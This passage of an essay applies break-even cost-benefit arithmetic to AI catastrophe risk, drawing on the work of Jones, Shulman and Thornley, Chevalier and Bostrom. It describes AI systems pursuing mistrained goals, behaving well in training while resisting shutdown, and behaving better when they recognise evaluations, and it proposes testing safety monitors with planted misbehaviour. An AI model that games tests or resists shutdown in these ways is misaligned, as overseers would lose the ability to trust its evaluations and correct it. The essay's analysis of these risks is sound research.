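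Doubling the value of a life changes a threshold most when deaths make up most of the loss. For an Airbus A320 carrying 130 people, doubling TSA's $9.1 million per life raises the loss from $1.3 billion to about $2.5 billion. The scanners would then break even if they averted one attack every 12 years instead of one every 6.4 years. The threshold barely changes for another 9/11. The premium therefore matters most for small attacks, although those don't always cause much fear. Mueller and Stewart note that the Fort Hood shooting did not seem to cause widespread anxiety.

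An analyst who doubles the value of each death, includes the economic damage frightened people cause, and then applies a factor of three for risk aversion may be counting the same fear three times. For the A320, the doubling and the factor of three together make the break-even attack rate nearly six times lower, even without the economic damage.

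## How much must an AI safety measure reduce the risk of catastrophe to repay its cost?

Economists and philosophers have applied the same arithmetic to the risk that advanced AI will kill most or all of humanity. This might happen if somebody uses AI to do harm, for example to design a virus deadlier than smallpox, or if developers lose control of a system more capable than they are.

Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley's *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* traces the loss of control over AI to the way developers train it. Developers score a system's outputs and adjust the system to score higher, but a high score may not reflect what they want. In one experiment, researchers trained a model to reach a coin at the right-hand end of a video game level. When they moved the coin, the model kept heading right. A far more capable system with the wrong goal could have reason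 to behave well in training and to resist anyone who later tried to switch it off.

No such catastrophe has happened, so estimates of the risk come from asking people. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) asked AI experts in May and June 2026 how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of the world's population within a five-year period. If AI progress is slow, the median expert puts the chance at 0.08 percent by 2030 and 2 percent by 2100. If AI can match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical tasks by 2030, the median estimates are 1 percent by 2030 and 10 percent by 2100.

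Other surveys give higher figures, partly because they cover different events. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) summarises a 2023 survey in which AI researchers estimated the chance of human extinction or a permanent, severe loss of human power, with no date set. The median answer was 5 percent and the mean 16.2 percent. In MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, experts gave 18 of 24 AI risks more than a 10 percent chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030, but $100 billion of damage, half the loss from 9/11, was enough to count as catastrophic.

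### The threshold for a single catastrophe

A country can suffer one bombing every 20 years, but it can't suffer one extinction every 20 years. For an event that can happen only once, the analyst replaces the attack rate with the chance that the event happens at all, and solves for how far a measure must lower that chance:

**break-even risk reduction = cost ÷ value of what would be lost**

Valuing each life at $10 million, the deaths of all 340 million people in the United States would be a loss of $3,400 trillion. Counting only that loss, a $10 billion safety programme breaks even if it lowers the chance of extinction by about 3 in a million. A programme costing $3 trillion over ten years, or roughly 1 percent of US GDP each year, has to lower it by about 0.09 percentage points.

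| Total cost | Break-even reduction, in chances per million | Share of a 1 percent risk | Share of a 0.1 percent risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 billion | 3 | 0.03 percent | 0.3 percent |
| $100 billion | 29 | 0.3 percent | 3 percent |
| $1 trillion | 294 | 3 percent | 29 percent |
| $3 trillion | 882 | 9 percent | 88 percent |

The cheapest programme repays its cost unless it is almost useless. Whether the most expensive one does depends heavily on the size of the risk. If the risk is large, the programme has to remove only 9 percent of it to break even, which sounds achievable, but if the risk is small, it has to remove 88 percent, which would take a nearly complete solution.

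Each American's share of the $3 trillion is about $8,800, or $880 a year for ten years, in return for a cut of 0.09 percentage points in the risk of dying. The calculation doesn't require anyone to pay the $3.4 quadrillion, which would be impossible because it is about 110 times what the country produces in a year.

The thresholds also assume that everyone would die. If deaths were spread evenly, the smallest catastrophe counted in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey would kill a tenth of Americans. The loss would then be a tenth as large, and every threshold would be ten times higher. The $3 trillion programme would have to remove 88 percent of a 1 percent risk, and it could not break even against a 0.08 percent risk even by eliminating it. The $10 billion programme would need to remove only about 4 percent of the 0.08 percent risk.

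The thresholds would be lower if the calculation included deaths in other countries. They would be higher if it discounted future losses, since the catastrophe may be years away. At a discount rate of 7 percent a year, a loss ten years from now counts for about half as much as the same loss today, so the thresholds would roughly double.

### Jones's comparison with Covid-19

*How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones 2025) uses the COVID-19 pandemic as a benchmark. The United States gave up about 4 percent of GDP, through reduced economic activity, in response to a disease with a mortality rate of around 0.3 percent. Many experts think the risk from AI over the next decade is at least that large, so Jones suggests that giving up a similar share of GDP to reduce it could be worthwhile.

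He does not rely heavily on the comparison, because the pandemic was short and he sees little reason to think that 4 percent was the right amount. The baseline is also a problem, because the 0.3 percent is the share of people who died even though others stayed at home. The lost output was the cost of preventing further deaths, and nobody knows exactly how many were prevented.

His second argument uses the value of a life directly. At $10 million per life, a person would pay $100,000 to avoid a 1 percent risk of death. That is more than annual GDP per person, about $85,000, but it protects perhaps 40 years of remaining life. If the danger is 10 to 20 years away, people could spread the payment over that time, at between 5 and 10 percent of income a year.

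This is the most that would be worth paying to remove the entire 1 percent risk. If the spending would remove only a fifth of the risk, the limit falls to between 1 and 2 percent of income.

### How the model represents effectiveness

Jones then builds a model to find the best budget. A typical person chooses how much to consume and how much to spend on safety during a period that ends with a one-time risk of extinction. In the baseline, the period lasts ten years and the risk is 1 percent if nobody spends anything on safety. The model gives no weight to future generations.

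Two assumptions determine what the money achieves. Half of the risk can't be removed at any price. Spending a full year's GDP removes half of the rest, a second year's GDP removes half of what is then left, and so on:

**remaining risk = 0.5 percent + 0.5 percent × 0.5^(years of GDP spent)**

In Jones's baseline, the best budget is 15.8 percent of GDP a year for ten years, or 1.58 years of GDP in total. This spending lowers the risk from 1 percent to 0.67 percent. The table shows what happens when Jones changes one assumption at a time.

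| Assumption changed | Best budget, as a share of GDP each year |
|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 15.8 percent |
| Risk of 0.5 percent instead of 1 percent | 8.3 percent |
| Risk of 2 percent | 23.2 percent |
| Only 20 percent of the risk can be removed | 5.9 percent |
| A year's GDP removes 20 percent of the removable risk | 7.2 percent |
| A year's GDP removes 80 percent of the removable risk | 12.5 percent |
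| The danger arrives in 20 years instead of ten | 10.2 percent |
| One future generation also counts | 29.5 percent |

More effective spending can lower the best budget, since less money is then enough to remove most of the removable risk.

Jones also ran 10 million simulations with inputs drawn from wide ranges, including a risk between zero and 2 percent. The best budget averaged 8.1 percent of GDP. It was at least 1 percent of GDP in 65 percent of the simulations and zero in 33 percent, mostly where a small risk coincided with ineffective spending. When he raised the maximum risk to 10 percent, the average rose to 20.7 percent of GDP, and the best budget was at least 1 percent of GDP in 87 percent of the simulations.

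### Does the recommended budget break even?

A sensible planner keeps spending until the last dollar brings only a dollar of benefit. The earlier dollars should each return more than that, so the best budget should yield an overall profit rather than just break even.

The baseline budget fails this check. It costs 1.58 years of income and lowers the risk by 0.33 percentage points. After discounting, Jones values a person's remaining life at about 120 years of consumption, and consumption equals income in the model. The benefit is therefore 0.0033 × 120, or about 0.4 years of income, which is roughly a quarter of the cost.

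In the March 2025 version of the paper, Jones treats the ten years as a single period but mismatches the units. He counts all ten years of spending when calculating how far the risk falls, but in effect only one year when comparing the cost with the value of the lives. Correcting this has the same effect in the model as dividing the risk by ten. A budget of 15.8 percent of GDP then requires a risk of 10 percent instead of 1 percent, and a budget of 8.3 percent requires a risk of 5 percent. At a risk of 1 percent, the best budget is zero, as it would be in most of the simulations with risks up to 2 percent.

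In the abstract of the book chapter that the paper became, Jones again reaches his main conclusion that spending at least 1 percent of GDP a year is worthwhile in most of the scenarios he considers. He also repeated the average of about 8 percent in an interview with Gilson (2026) for Stanford's business school.

The simple threshold gives a clearer idea of what that 1 percent requires. Ten years of it is about a tenth of a year's GDP, which on Jones's curve removes 7 percent of the removable risk, or 3.3 percent of the total. The programme breaks even if that is worth 0.088 percentage points:

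**0.088 percentage points ÷ 0.033 = a total risk of about 2.6 percent**

Spending 1 percent of GDP can still be justified, but only at a higher risk than Jones's baseline. It would be worthwhile at the 5 percent median from the 2023 survey if the danger is expected within about ten years. At a 1 percent risk, it would not be worthwhile unless the spending is more effective than Jones assumes.

On Jones's curve, $10 billion lowers a 1 percent risk by only about one chance in a million, and it would have to lower it by three in a million to break even. The curve may well understate the effect of the first few billion dollars, which could pay for the most promising research. Its returns hardly diminish until spending reaches trillions, and Jones had no data with which to choose its shape.

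Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, calculate the budget by comparing a future in which AI might end in disaster with one in which society gives up a share of its consumption every year, forever, and is certain to be safe. They find that a planner acting for everyone would give up at least 10 percent of consumption, even if the risk is near the low end of AI experts' estimates. The share the planner would give up for complete safety is a ceiling on what any safety measure is worth, and a programme that removes a tenth of the risk is worth much less.

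### What the United States pays to stop asteroids

People may not be willing to pay what these calculations recommend. *Existential AI risk* (Chevalier, 2025), a published comment on Jones's paper, looks at large asteroids, which could also end civilisation and which governments already spend money to guard against. NASA has worked seriously on deflecting asteroids since 2015, and in 2022 it changed the path of a harmless one by crashing a spacecraft into it.

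Chevalier turns the break-even formula round and solves for the value of a life. She puts the yearly chance of an asteroid strike that would devastate the United States at 2.4 in a million and guesses that NASA's work has halved it. Over ten years, that lowers the risk by 12 in a million, at a generously estimated cost of $3 billion:

**$3 billion ÷ (340 million people × 0.000012) = roughly $0.75 million per life**

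Jones values a life ten years from now at $7.5 million. If officials used a tenth of that, $0.75 million, when they considered AI, the $3 trillion programme would have to lower the risk by 1.2 percentage points, which is impossible if the whole risk is 1 percent. The $10 billion programme would have to lower it by about 39 in a million, which still looks modest.

Her estimate is probably somewhat low. Nearly half of the 2.4 in a million comes from smaller asteroids that could destroy a city, and the formula treats each of them as killing the entire population. With only the civilisation-ending asteroids, the implied value is about $1.2 million per life. But she counts just ten years of benefits, although she thinks the reduction lasts as long as NASA keeps watching the sky. Counting more years would lower the implied value.

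Low spending does not show that extinction matters less than Jones thinks. Chevalier accepts that Jones's figures may be right about what governments ought to spend, if the loss from extinction is the sum of the individual deaths. She suggests that spending may be low because people see extinction as less bad than that sum, or because they care a great deal but cannot judge very small probabilities, and so put little pressure on politicians. The second explanation fits the polls better. In a 2023 Pew Research Center survey, only 9 percent of American adults thought NASA should not work on asteroid defence.

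She also points out that people who stayed at home during the pandemic mainly protected themselves, and a government that bought vaccines could give them to its own citizens first. But deflecting an asteroid protects everyone, so each country has a reason to let others pay. Europe spends about half as much per person as the United States, and other countries spend almost nothing.

This helps to explain low spending, but it does not raise the American threshold, which is based only on American lives. The measure repays its cost to the United States even if foreigners benefit without paying. Waiting makes sense only if somebody else would pay, and another country might respond to American caution on AI by taking more risks.

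### A package against three dangers

Shulman and Thornley argue for spending to prevent catastrophes, but they don't model the best budget. They propose a package of measures for the US government and ask whether it passes an ordinary cost-benefit test. The package covers pandemics and nuclear war as well as AI, with measures such as vaccines for the virus families most likely to cause a pandemic, a network to detect new pathogens in waste water, taking missiles off high alert, and research on AI safety and governance.

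They expect it to cost less than $400 billion over a decade. Their itemised estimate is $319.6 billion, including about $300 billion for biological threats and up to $10 billion for AI safety and governance.

The risk estimates come mainly from the philosopher Toby Ord, who puts the chance of catastrophe over the next century at 10 percent for AI, 3 percent for engineered pandemics and 5 percent for nuclear war. Together these give about 17 percent a century, or 1.85 percent a decade if the risk stays constant. A catastrophe here means at least 5 billion deaths in a world of at most 9 billion people, so each American's chance of dying in one within ten years is about 1 percent, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

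Shulman and Thornley assume that the package lowers the chance of catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points over the decade. They defend this by imagining a thousand worlds that fit everything we know about ours, and asking whether the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one of them. They consider that a low bar. A reduction of 0.1 points saves an average of 181,500 American lives. They value each at $7 million, the bottom of the Department of Transportation's range at the time, and discount at 7 percent as if every benefit came at the end of the decade:

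**181,500 × $7 million ÷ 1.07¹⁰ = $646 billion**

The package therefore returns about 1.6 times its cost even on these cautious inputs. Shulman and Thornley think 0.5 percentage points is a better estimate of the risk reduction, which raises the benefit-cost ratio to more than five. The ratio rises to over 20 if each life is also valued at $11.8 million and the discount rate is 3 percent.

All three ratios depend on a risk reduction that the authors assumed, so the break-even threshold is more informative. On the cautious inputs, the package breaks even if it lowers the risk of catastrophe by 0.06 percentage points, or about 1 in 1,600. That is 3 percent of the risk they estimate for the decade. A sceptic who thinks the true risk is a tenth as large would have to believe that the package removes about a third of it to conclude that it breaks even.

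We can learn little about AI in particular from this result, because more than nine-tenths of the money goes to measures against biological threats, which are much easier to justify. Covid-19 cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion, so lowering the yearly chance of another such pandemic by 0.2 percentage points is worth $32 billion a year, which is more than Shulman and Thornley's pandemic measures cost. Pandemics of that size have occurred about once a century, so a cut of 0.2 points means preventing one in five. On this basis, the package could pass a cost-benefit test even if its AI spending achieved nothing.

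On the same cautious inputs, the $10 billion for AI breaks even if it lowers the chance of catastrophe by about 15 in a million over the decade. Ord's estimate of a 10 percent risk from AI per century is about 1 percent per decade, so the research and governance would have to remove about 0.15 percent of that risk.

### Why they leave out future generations

Many people who worry about extinction care most about the people who would never be born. Counting them makes the loss so large that a tiny reduction in risk is enough to break even, and very few programmes would fail the test. If a catastrophe would prevent a trillion future lives, and an analyst values each at $10 million, a $3 trillion programme breaks even by lowering the risk by 3 in ten million.

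Shulman and Thornley argue for leaving future generations out of government policy, partly because many voters do not accept that it would be an overwhelming loss if future people never existed. A government that did accept this would have to impose extreme costs on the living for tiny reductions in risk. It might cut pensions and medical care to pay for sealed underground colonies whose residents could rebuild civilisation, and it would soon lose the support of most citizens.

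They also argue that present people's interests are enough to justify the package. About 80 percent of the years of life it would save would go to Americans already alive, so it is worth at least $517 billion to them alone, which is still more than it costs. In one of his cases, Jones takes a middle course by counting a single future generation the size of the present one. That triples the value of what would be lost and cuts any break-even threshold to a third.

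### What is spent now

*AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) lists the main charitable funders of AI safety work. Its figures, many of them best guesses, add up to roughly $0.55 billion for 2025 and $1.8 billion expected for 2026, with some double counting. More than half comes from Coefficient Giving, which expects to give $1 billion in 2026.

Jones told Gilson that 1 percent of US GDP is more than $310 billion a year, about 170 times the expected grants. The bulletin leaves out safety spending by AI companies and governments. Even if they spent ten times as much as the charities, the total would be about $20 billion, or 6 percent of Jones's figure. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* puts private investment in AI in the United States at $285.9 billion in 2025. Chevalier wrote in September 2025 that Congress and the president had maintained the asteroid defence budget for 2026 while cutting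 spending on AI risk.

The expected grants for 2026 break even if they lower the chance of extinction by about one in two million. This makes a strong case for the present level of spending and for a good deal more, but not necessarily for 170 times as much. Raising the budget from $2 billion to $310 billion a year would break even only if each year's additional $308 billion lowered the risk by a further 90 in a million or so.

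Most of these proposals involve spending public money, but a government can also impose rules on AI developers. Under the 2003 circular, a US agency that wrote a major rule to prevent AI catastrophe should carry out a threshold analysis if it could not quantify the main benefit. *Could regulatory cost-benefit analysis stop frontier AI* notes that opponents could attack a rule's cost-benefit analysis to persuade the agency or the White House to drop the rule, although groups outside government are less likely to have the expertise to do so.

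Arguments over AI rules have often been about paperwork. The Bureau of Industry and Security, part of the US Department of Commerce, proposed a rule that would require AI developers to report to it, and officials estimated that compliance would take 333 hours in the first year. *How Much Might AI Legislation Cost in the US?*, from the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, reports estimates from three chatbots, the highest of which was 1,140 hours.

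Suppose each of 100 companies had to do this work at $200 an hour. The rule would cost $7 million using the official estimate of the hours and $23 million using the chatbot's. To break even, it would have to lower the chance of extinction by 2 in a billion at the lower cost or 7 in a billion at the higher one. Few officials could tell whether the rule would reduce the risk by more or less than either amount, so the number of hours matters much less than whether the reports would lead anyone to prevent a catastrophe.

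## What is lost when the method moves from attacks to an AI catastrophe?

An official can check the air marshals' threshold against 25 years without a successful hijacking. To break even, a $10 billion AI safety programme has to lower the risk of extinction by about 3 in a million, and there is no similar record to check that figure against. The chance of a decade without a catastrophe is 99 percent if the true risk is 1 percent a decade, and 99.9 percent if it is 0.1 percent, so a decade without one gives an official almost no evidence about which risk is correct.

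Shulman and Thornley reply that near misses, trends and forecasts can still guide estimates of the risk, and that these estimates often only need to exceed some low value. They rely on published forecasts, although they admit that AI researchers' answers in one earlier survey varied implausibly with small changes in the wording. Their reply works for the size of the risk, but the threshold concerns how much of that risk a programme would remove, so a 10 percent risk doesn't justify a programme that doesn't work.

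### Why a better test result is not a smaller risk

AI developers can at least measure how often their models misbehave in tests, but a sign of trouble can become rarer while the trouble grows. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* describes how the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tested Claude Opus 4.6, a model made by the AI company Anthropic. The model correctly identified 80 percent of the tests, up from 72 percent for its predecessor, but it disclosed that it was aware of being tested in only 2.3 percent of interactions, down from 11 percent. Someone who counted only those disclosures would have concluded that the newer model noticed tests less often.

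A model that can tell a test from real use may behave better in the test. In an invented example, bad behaviour falls from 40 percent of test scenarios with an old model to 4 percent with a new one. The new model recognises 80 percent of the scenarios as tests and behaves well in all of those, but misbehaves in 20 percent of the rest. If the old model recognised none of the scenarios as tests, the real rate of bad behaviour has only halved, from 40 to 20 percent, although the measured rate fell tenfold.

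Outsiders can't yet make this correction for real models. cheema (2026) notes in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that Anthropic found signs that test awareness shaped a choice in 43 percent of its audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, compared with 36 percent for an earlier model. But cheema says the company gave little or no estimate of how much this changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

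Even if the tenfold fall is real and a $10 billion programme caused it, an analyst can't lower the estimated risk of extinction from 1 percent to 0.1 percent. That would assume that the whole risk comes from this one behaviour and that more powerful models will improve as much as the tested one did. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists sudden changes with scale among the limitations of its assessment, as well as the possibility that models have stronger hidden abilities than the company believes.

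The analyst can instead ask how much of the risk would have to come from this behaviour for the programme to break even:

**0.0003 percentage points ÷ (1 percentage point × 0.9) = about one part in 3,000**

Few people would deny that a serious kind of misbehaviour accounts for at least one part in 3,000 of the risk. The programme therefore passes, but the test result contributed very little to that verdict, because a fall from 40 to 20 percent would have led to the same one.

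Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 rates the overall risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models as "low rather than very low", because recent incidents in cybersecurity tests had made the company less certain. An official can't put this rating into the formula because it is in words. If "very low" means one in a million, a $10 billion programme can't break even by removing the whole risk, but if "low" means one in a thousand, it has to remove only 0.3 percent of the risk.

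Stewart and Mueller also guessed when they gave 11 layers of airport security a 10 percent chance each, but anyone can compare the number of successful hijackings their guesses imply with the number that happened.

A better reply is to measure one step of a fault tree, as border officials might. Suppose a catastrophe requires a model to attempt something dangerous and the company's monitoring to miss it. Testers can plant dangerous behaviour and count how often the monitoring misses it. If an improvement cuts the misses from 40 to 20 percent, it halves the risk of this kind of catastrophe. This test has the same weakness as with skilled hijackers, because the models most likely to attempt something dangerous may also be the best at hiding it.

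### When nearly everything passes

Break-even analysis was useful for aviation because it separated cockpit barriers, which passed the test, from air marshals, which failed it. AI programmes hardly ever fail it. A $100 million project breaks even if it lowers the risk of extinction by 3 in 100 million. An official who thinks the project has a 1 in 10 million chance of preventing extinction should therefore approve it, along with any other project that costs the same and seems equally promising.

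The remedy is to stop asking whether each programme passes and compare what they achieve with limited resources. Here are two invented programmes:

| | Programme A | Programme B |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | $100 million | $1 billion |
| Reduction in the risk of extinction | 5 in a million | 20 in a million |
| Cost of each one-in-a-million reduction | $20 million | $50 million |
| Researchers needed | 500 | 200 |
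| Reduction per 100 researchers | 1 in a million | 10 in a million |

At $10 million per life, a one-in-a-million reduction in risk is worth $3.4 billion to the United States, so both programmes pass easily. If money is scarce, A should come first because it costs less for each reduction. If there are only 500 qualified researchers, B should come first because it needs 200 of them and achieves four times as much as A would with all 500.

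These rankings stay the same whatever the value of a life, and even if the estimates for both programmes are ten times too high, but they require knowing which programme works better. Experts may find that easier to judge than the absolute reduction, though those who work on a programme are likely to overrate it.

Whether Shulman and Thornley's package passes the test also depends on the dollar value placed on a year of life. Health economists often measure what a treatment costs per quality-adjusted life year, meaning a year of life in full health. At $100,000 per year of life, Shulman and Thornley value the package's assumed 0.1-percentage-point cut in risk at $412 billion, just above the $400 billion ceiling on its cost. At the more familiar US figure of $50,000, the benefit would be $206 billion and the package would fail. They object that the $50,000 figure dates from the mid-1990s and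 has no particular moral significance. They also believe that many of the individual measures would pass even at that figure.

An even stricter test would compare the AI programme with other uses of the money. Suppose a foreign-aid programme could save lives for $5,000 each. With $10 billion it would save two million people, or one in 4,000 of the world's population. To save as many people alive today on average, the AI programme would have to lower the risk of extinction by 250 in a million instead of 3. Governments don't normally apply that standard to domestic safety spending, but a charity that can fund either programme should use it.

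### Measures that may backfire

So far, the worst a programme could do was waste money. But some measures might raise the risk. If a measure lowers the risk by *d* when it works, raises it by *h* when it backfires, and has a probability *q* of backfiring, it breaks even only if:

**(1 − q) × d − q × h ≥ threshold**

Suppose a $10 billion programme lowers the risk by 20 in a million if it works and raises it by 60 in a million if it backfires. With a 10 percent chance of backfiring, the average reduction is 18 − 6, or 12 in a million, which is four times the threshold. With a 30 percent chance, it is 14 − 18, so the programme raises the risk by 4 in a million on average. At $10 million per American life, that increase is equivalent to a loss of $13.6 billion, on top of the $10 billion spent.

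The programme breaks even at a 21 percent chance of backfiring. If it were free, the break-even chance would be 25 percent, so the $10 billion cost hardly affects the result, which depends almost entirely on whether the programme helps or harms.

Binder's *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk* (2021) suggests one way that good safety research could do harm. Developers who value only their own survival may accept larger risks than would be best for humanity, so giving them safety techniques may not always reduce the danger. For example, a developer who will accept at most a 10 percent risk of catastrophe would hold back a system with a 20 percent risk. If a new technique halves that risk, the developer releases the system, and the world faces a 10 percent risk that it did not face before. The technique still helps if the developer would soon have released the system anyway.

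Restrictions can backfire too. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) lists more than a dozen ways a pause in AI development, or a campaign for one, could do harm. The work might move to less careful developers, to less cooperative countries or, if the pause exempts national security, to the military. Computer chips might keep improving during the pause, so that AI advances dangerously fast when it ends.

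Security measures can also backfire. Baggage screening caused extra road deaths by leading some travellers to drive instead of fly, but economists could estimate those deaths from accident records. With AI, nobody in a world that survived could tell whether a pause in development had raised or lowered the chance of survival by 20 in a million.

The possibility of harm favours measures with a limited downside. It does not by itself favour doing nothing, since cancelling a useful programme also raises the risk. One of Bostrom's examples is a leading developer that uses its head start to pause and take extra precautions. The pause needs no new enforcement powers and ends when a competitor catches up. An international ban could last much longer, but he thinks it might become permanent or need a dangerously powerful enforcement system. An analyst should therefore use a larger *h* for the ban,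 and probably a larger *d*.

### Pricing everyone's life at once

The value of a statistical life is estimated largely from jobs with an extra yearly risk of death of about one in 10,000. Critics can fairly question whether it still applies when everyone could die, both because of the size of the risk and because people would die together.

The size of the risk is less of a problem than it looks. The risk in those jobs is one in 10,000, or 100 in a million, and a $10 billion programme has to achieve a reduction of only 3 in a million. Even the $3 trillion programme's threshold of 882 in a million is only about nine times that risk.

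The estimate becomes inaccurate when someone uses it to price the removal of a large risk. *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones, 2023) puts the value of a year of life to an average American at about $250,000, or six times what that person consumes in a year. Simple multiplication implies that the person would give up 6 percent of consumption to avoid a 1 percent risk of death, and 60 percent to avoid a 10 percent risk. But each further cut in consumption hurts more than the last. One of the standard formulas that Jones uses to allow for this gives 5.7 and 37.5 percent instead. Multiplication is therefore almost right for the 1 percent risk but overstates the payment for the 10 percent risk by more than half.

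The worry about people dying together is harder to settle. Jones treats a 10 percent chance that everyone dies as equivalent to the certain death of 10 percent of the population, because each person's risk is the same. He accepts that many people see the first as worse. The philosopher Derek Parfit held that a war that killed everyone would be many times worse than one that killed 99 percent, because it would also prevent all future lives. But Chevalier notes that philosophers do not all agree that extinction is bad.

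An official can add this judgement to the formula as a multiplier. If extinction is ten times as bad as the sum of the individual deaths, the $10 billion programme has to lower the risk by only 0.3 in a million to break even. If it is half as bad, the programme has to lower the risk by 6 in a million. The choice of multiplier hardly matters for a cheap programme, since nobody can tell which of those reductions it would achieve. It matters more for a $3 trillion programme against a 1 percent risk, which would have to remove 1 percent of the risk with the first multiplier and 18 percent with the second.

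### Can a high risk make safety work less valuable?

The philosopher David Thorstad argues in *High risk, low reward* that believing extinction is likely can undermine the belief that preventing it is extremely valuable. People who think extinction is likely usually believe both.

His simplest model gives every century of human existence the same value and the same risk of extinction. If the risk is 20 percent a century, the future is worth an average of only four centuries, because humanity probably won't last long. If it is 0.1 percent, the future is worth 999 centuries. Lowering this century's risk, while leaving later risks unchanged, is worth:

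**reduction in risk ÷ risk per century**

Cutting this century's risk of extinction by 0.1 percentage points is worth 50 years of human existence if the risk is 0.2 percent per century, but only six months if it is 20 percent. The cut is worth a hundredth as much at the higher risk because humanity would probably go extinct soon afterwards from something else.

Thorstad finds that more optimistic assumptions do not remove the problem. Suppose a century's value grows with the square of its number, counting from the present one. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth is then worth 495 times the value of the present century if the risk is 2 percent per century, but only 4.5 times if it is 20 percent. If centuries do not grow in value, even a programme that cut the risk by a tenth in every future century would be worth only five-ninths of a century at the 20 percent risk.

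The best reply is that the danger may be temporary. Thorstad calls this the time of perils hypothesis and doubts that there is good evidence for it. If the risk is 20 percent this century and 0.1 percent in every later one, humanity can expect a very long future if it survives this century, and cutting this century's risk by one percentage point is worth ten centuries. But if the 20 percent risk lasts for 20 centuries before it drops, the same cut is worth only about a fifth of a century.

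*Extinction risk and longtermism*, a critique of Thorstad's work, replies that the long-run risk may be much lower than such figures suggest. It cites the economist Yew-Kwang Ng, who thinks that a well-known estimate of 0.1 percent a year is at least ten times too high. This reply defends the value of safety work, but it gives up the pessimism about later centuries.

Thorstad's argument strongly challenges justifications for AI spending that count distant generations. It barely changes thresholds that count only people alive now, because most of them will die within a century anyway. If people have 40 years left on average, an additional extinction risk of 20 percent a century shortens that to about 37. The break-even risk reduction then rises by about 9 percent, so the $10 billion programme still needs to reduce the risk by only about 3 in a million.

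### The price of waiting

A research grant costs the same however powerful AI turns out to be. A delay costs more the more good AI would do. Bostrom points out that 170,000 people die every day, which is about 62 million a year, and that superintelligence might cure the diseases and ageing that kill most of them. Suppose AI would eventually prevent all 60 million or so deaths a year, and a delay postpones that by one year. Counting only people alive now:

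**60 million ÷ 8 billion = 0.75 percentage points**

The delay has to lower the risk of extinction by at least that much to save more lives than it loses. This is more than eight times the reduction that the $3 trillion programme has to achieve. The figure would be about the same even if the cures took decades to reach everyone, because the delay would push back the whole process by a year.

The table shows how much of the risk a one-year delay would have to remove.

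| Risk of extinction without the delay | If AI would prevent all deaths | If it would prevent half | If it would prevent a tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 percent | 75 percent | 38 percent | 8 percent |
| 5 percent | 15 percent | 8 percent | 2 percent |
| 20 percent | 4 percent | 2 percent | 0.4 percent |

Unlike the cheap research programmes, a one-year delay can clearly fail the break-even test. Someone who thinks the risk is 1 percent and expects AI to cure all diseases should oppose the delay unless it would remove most of the danger. A modest improvement in safety would be enough to justify it for someone who thinks the risk is 20 percent.

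Whether a delay is worthwhile also differs from person to person. If AI would prevent all deaths, someone with a 10 percent chance of dying this year loses from a one-year delay unless the delay cuts the risk of extinction by at least 10 percentage points. A healthy 20-year-old, whose yearly chance of death is about 0.07 percent, gains if the delay cuts that risk by slightly more than 0.07 percentage points.

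#### Growth or cures?

Jones studied a related choice in a 2023 paper, published in a journal in 2024. Society can either do without advanced AI or adopt it and accept a single, immediate risk of extinction. With AI, consumption grows by 10 percent a year instead of 2 percent. He calculated the largest risk worth taking for several levels of risk aversion, which here measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value.

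| Risk aversion | Faster growth only | Faster growth, and AI halves the death rate |
|---|---|---|
| About 1 | 35 percent | 57 percent |
| 2 | 4.9 percent | 29 percent |
| 3 | 1.9 percent | 26.5 percent |

At the two higher levels, even infinite consumption would justify a risk of only 7.1 or 2.6 percent, because people who are already rich gain little from more money. Longer lives justify far more risk because, as Jones puts it, they are "in the same units" as the risk of extinction.

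He doesn't calculate the harm from a delay, but his model can be used to do so. With a risk aversion of 2 and no cures, postponing the faster growth by a year does as much harm as about 0.2 percentage points of extinction risk. So the loss of cures accounts for most of the harm from waiting if AI would prevent all deaths, but lost growth matters more if it would prevent only a tenth of them.

#### Bostrom's case for a short pause

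Bostrom begins with a choice between superintelligence now and never. He assumes that people have 40 years left on average without it, and that they would have 1,400 years if everyone had the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old. Launching it immediately then raises life expectancy as long as the risk that it kills everyone is below 97 percent:

**1 − 40 ÷ 1,400 = 97 percent**

This figure depends heavily on the 1,400 years. If AI added only 20 years to people's lives, the highest acceptable risk would fall to 33 percent. The figure is also a threshold for giving up AI forever, so it can't be used to judge whether a one-year delay is worthwhile.

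When Bostrom models a risk that declines as safety research advances, his basic model overstates the loss from short delays. He converts the 40 years of remaining life into a constant 2.5 percent chance of dying each year. For eight billion people, that means 200 million deaths in the first year, more than three times the real number. Most people alive today are young enough to outlive a short delay by many years.

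If the risk starts at 20 percent and each year of safety work removes a tenth of what remains, the best delay under Bostrom's formula is about eight months. With the actual death rate of 0.75 percent, the best delay is about 11 years, or somewhat less after allowing for the aging of today's population.

His fuller models are less sensitive to the death rate. They discount the future by 3 percent a year and assume that safety work goes fastest just after the system exists, when researchers can study it directly, and then slows down. In many of these cases the best pause lasts between a few months and a few years, and it does not become dramatically longer even if the death rate falls almost to zero. The case for a short pause therefore rests mainly on the assumed pace of safety research, and there is no more evidence for that assumption than for any other estimate of how much AI risk can be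 reduced.

In *Full speed ahead*, Häggström reads Bostrom's paper as an argument for accelerating AI and calls that position abhorrent. Bostrom does favour moving quickly until the technology is ready and then being prepared to slow down. But he says the models alone do not support any particular policy, and he deliberately leaves out future generations.

Counting future generations makes a delay easier to justify. If counting one future generation triples the loss from extinction, as in Jones's 2025 calculation, a year's delay has to cut the risk by only 0.25 percentage points. The harm from the delay stays the same because people born later would get the cures anyway. In the 2023 paper, however, giving more weight to the future can raise the acceptable risk above 90 percent if AI halves the death rate. That result applies to a choice between adopting AI now and never adopting it, which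 would shorten the lives of every later generation.

### Harms that analysts can count

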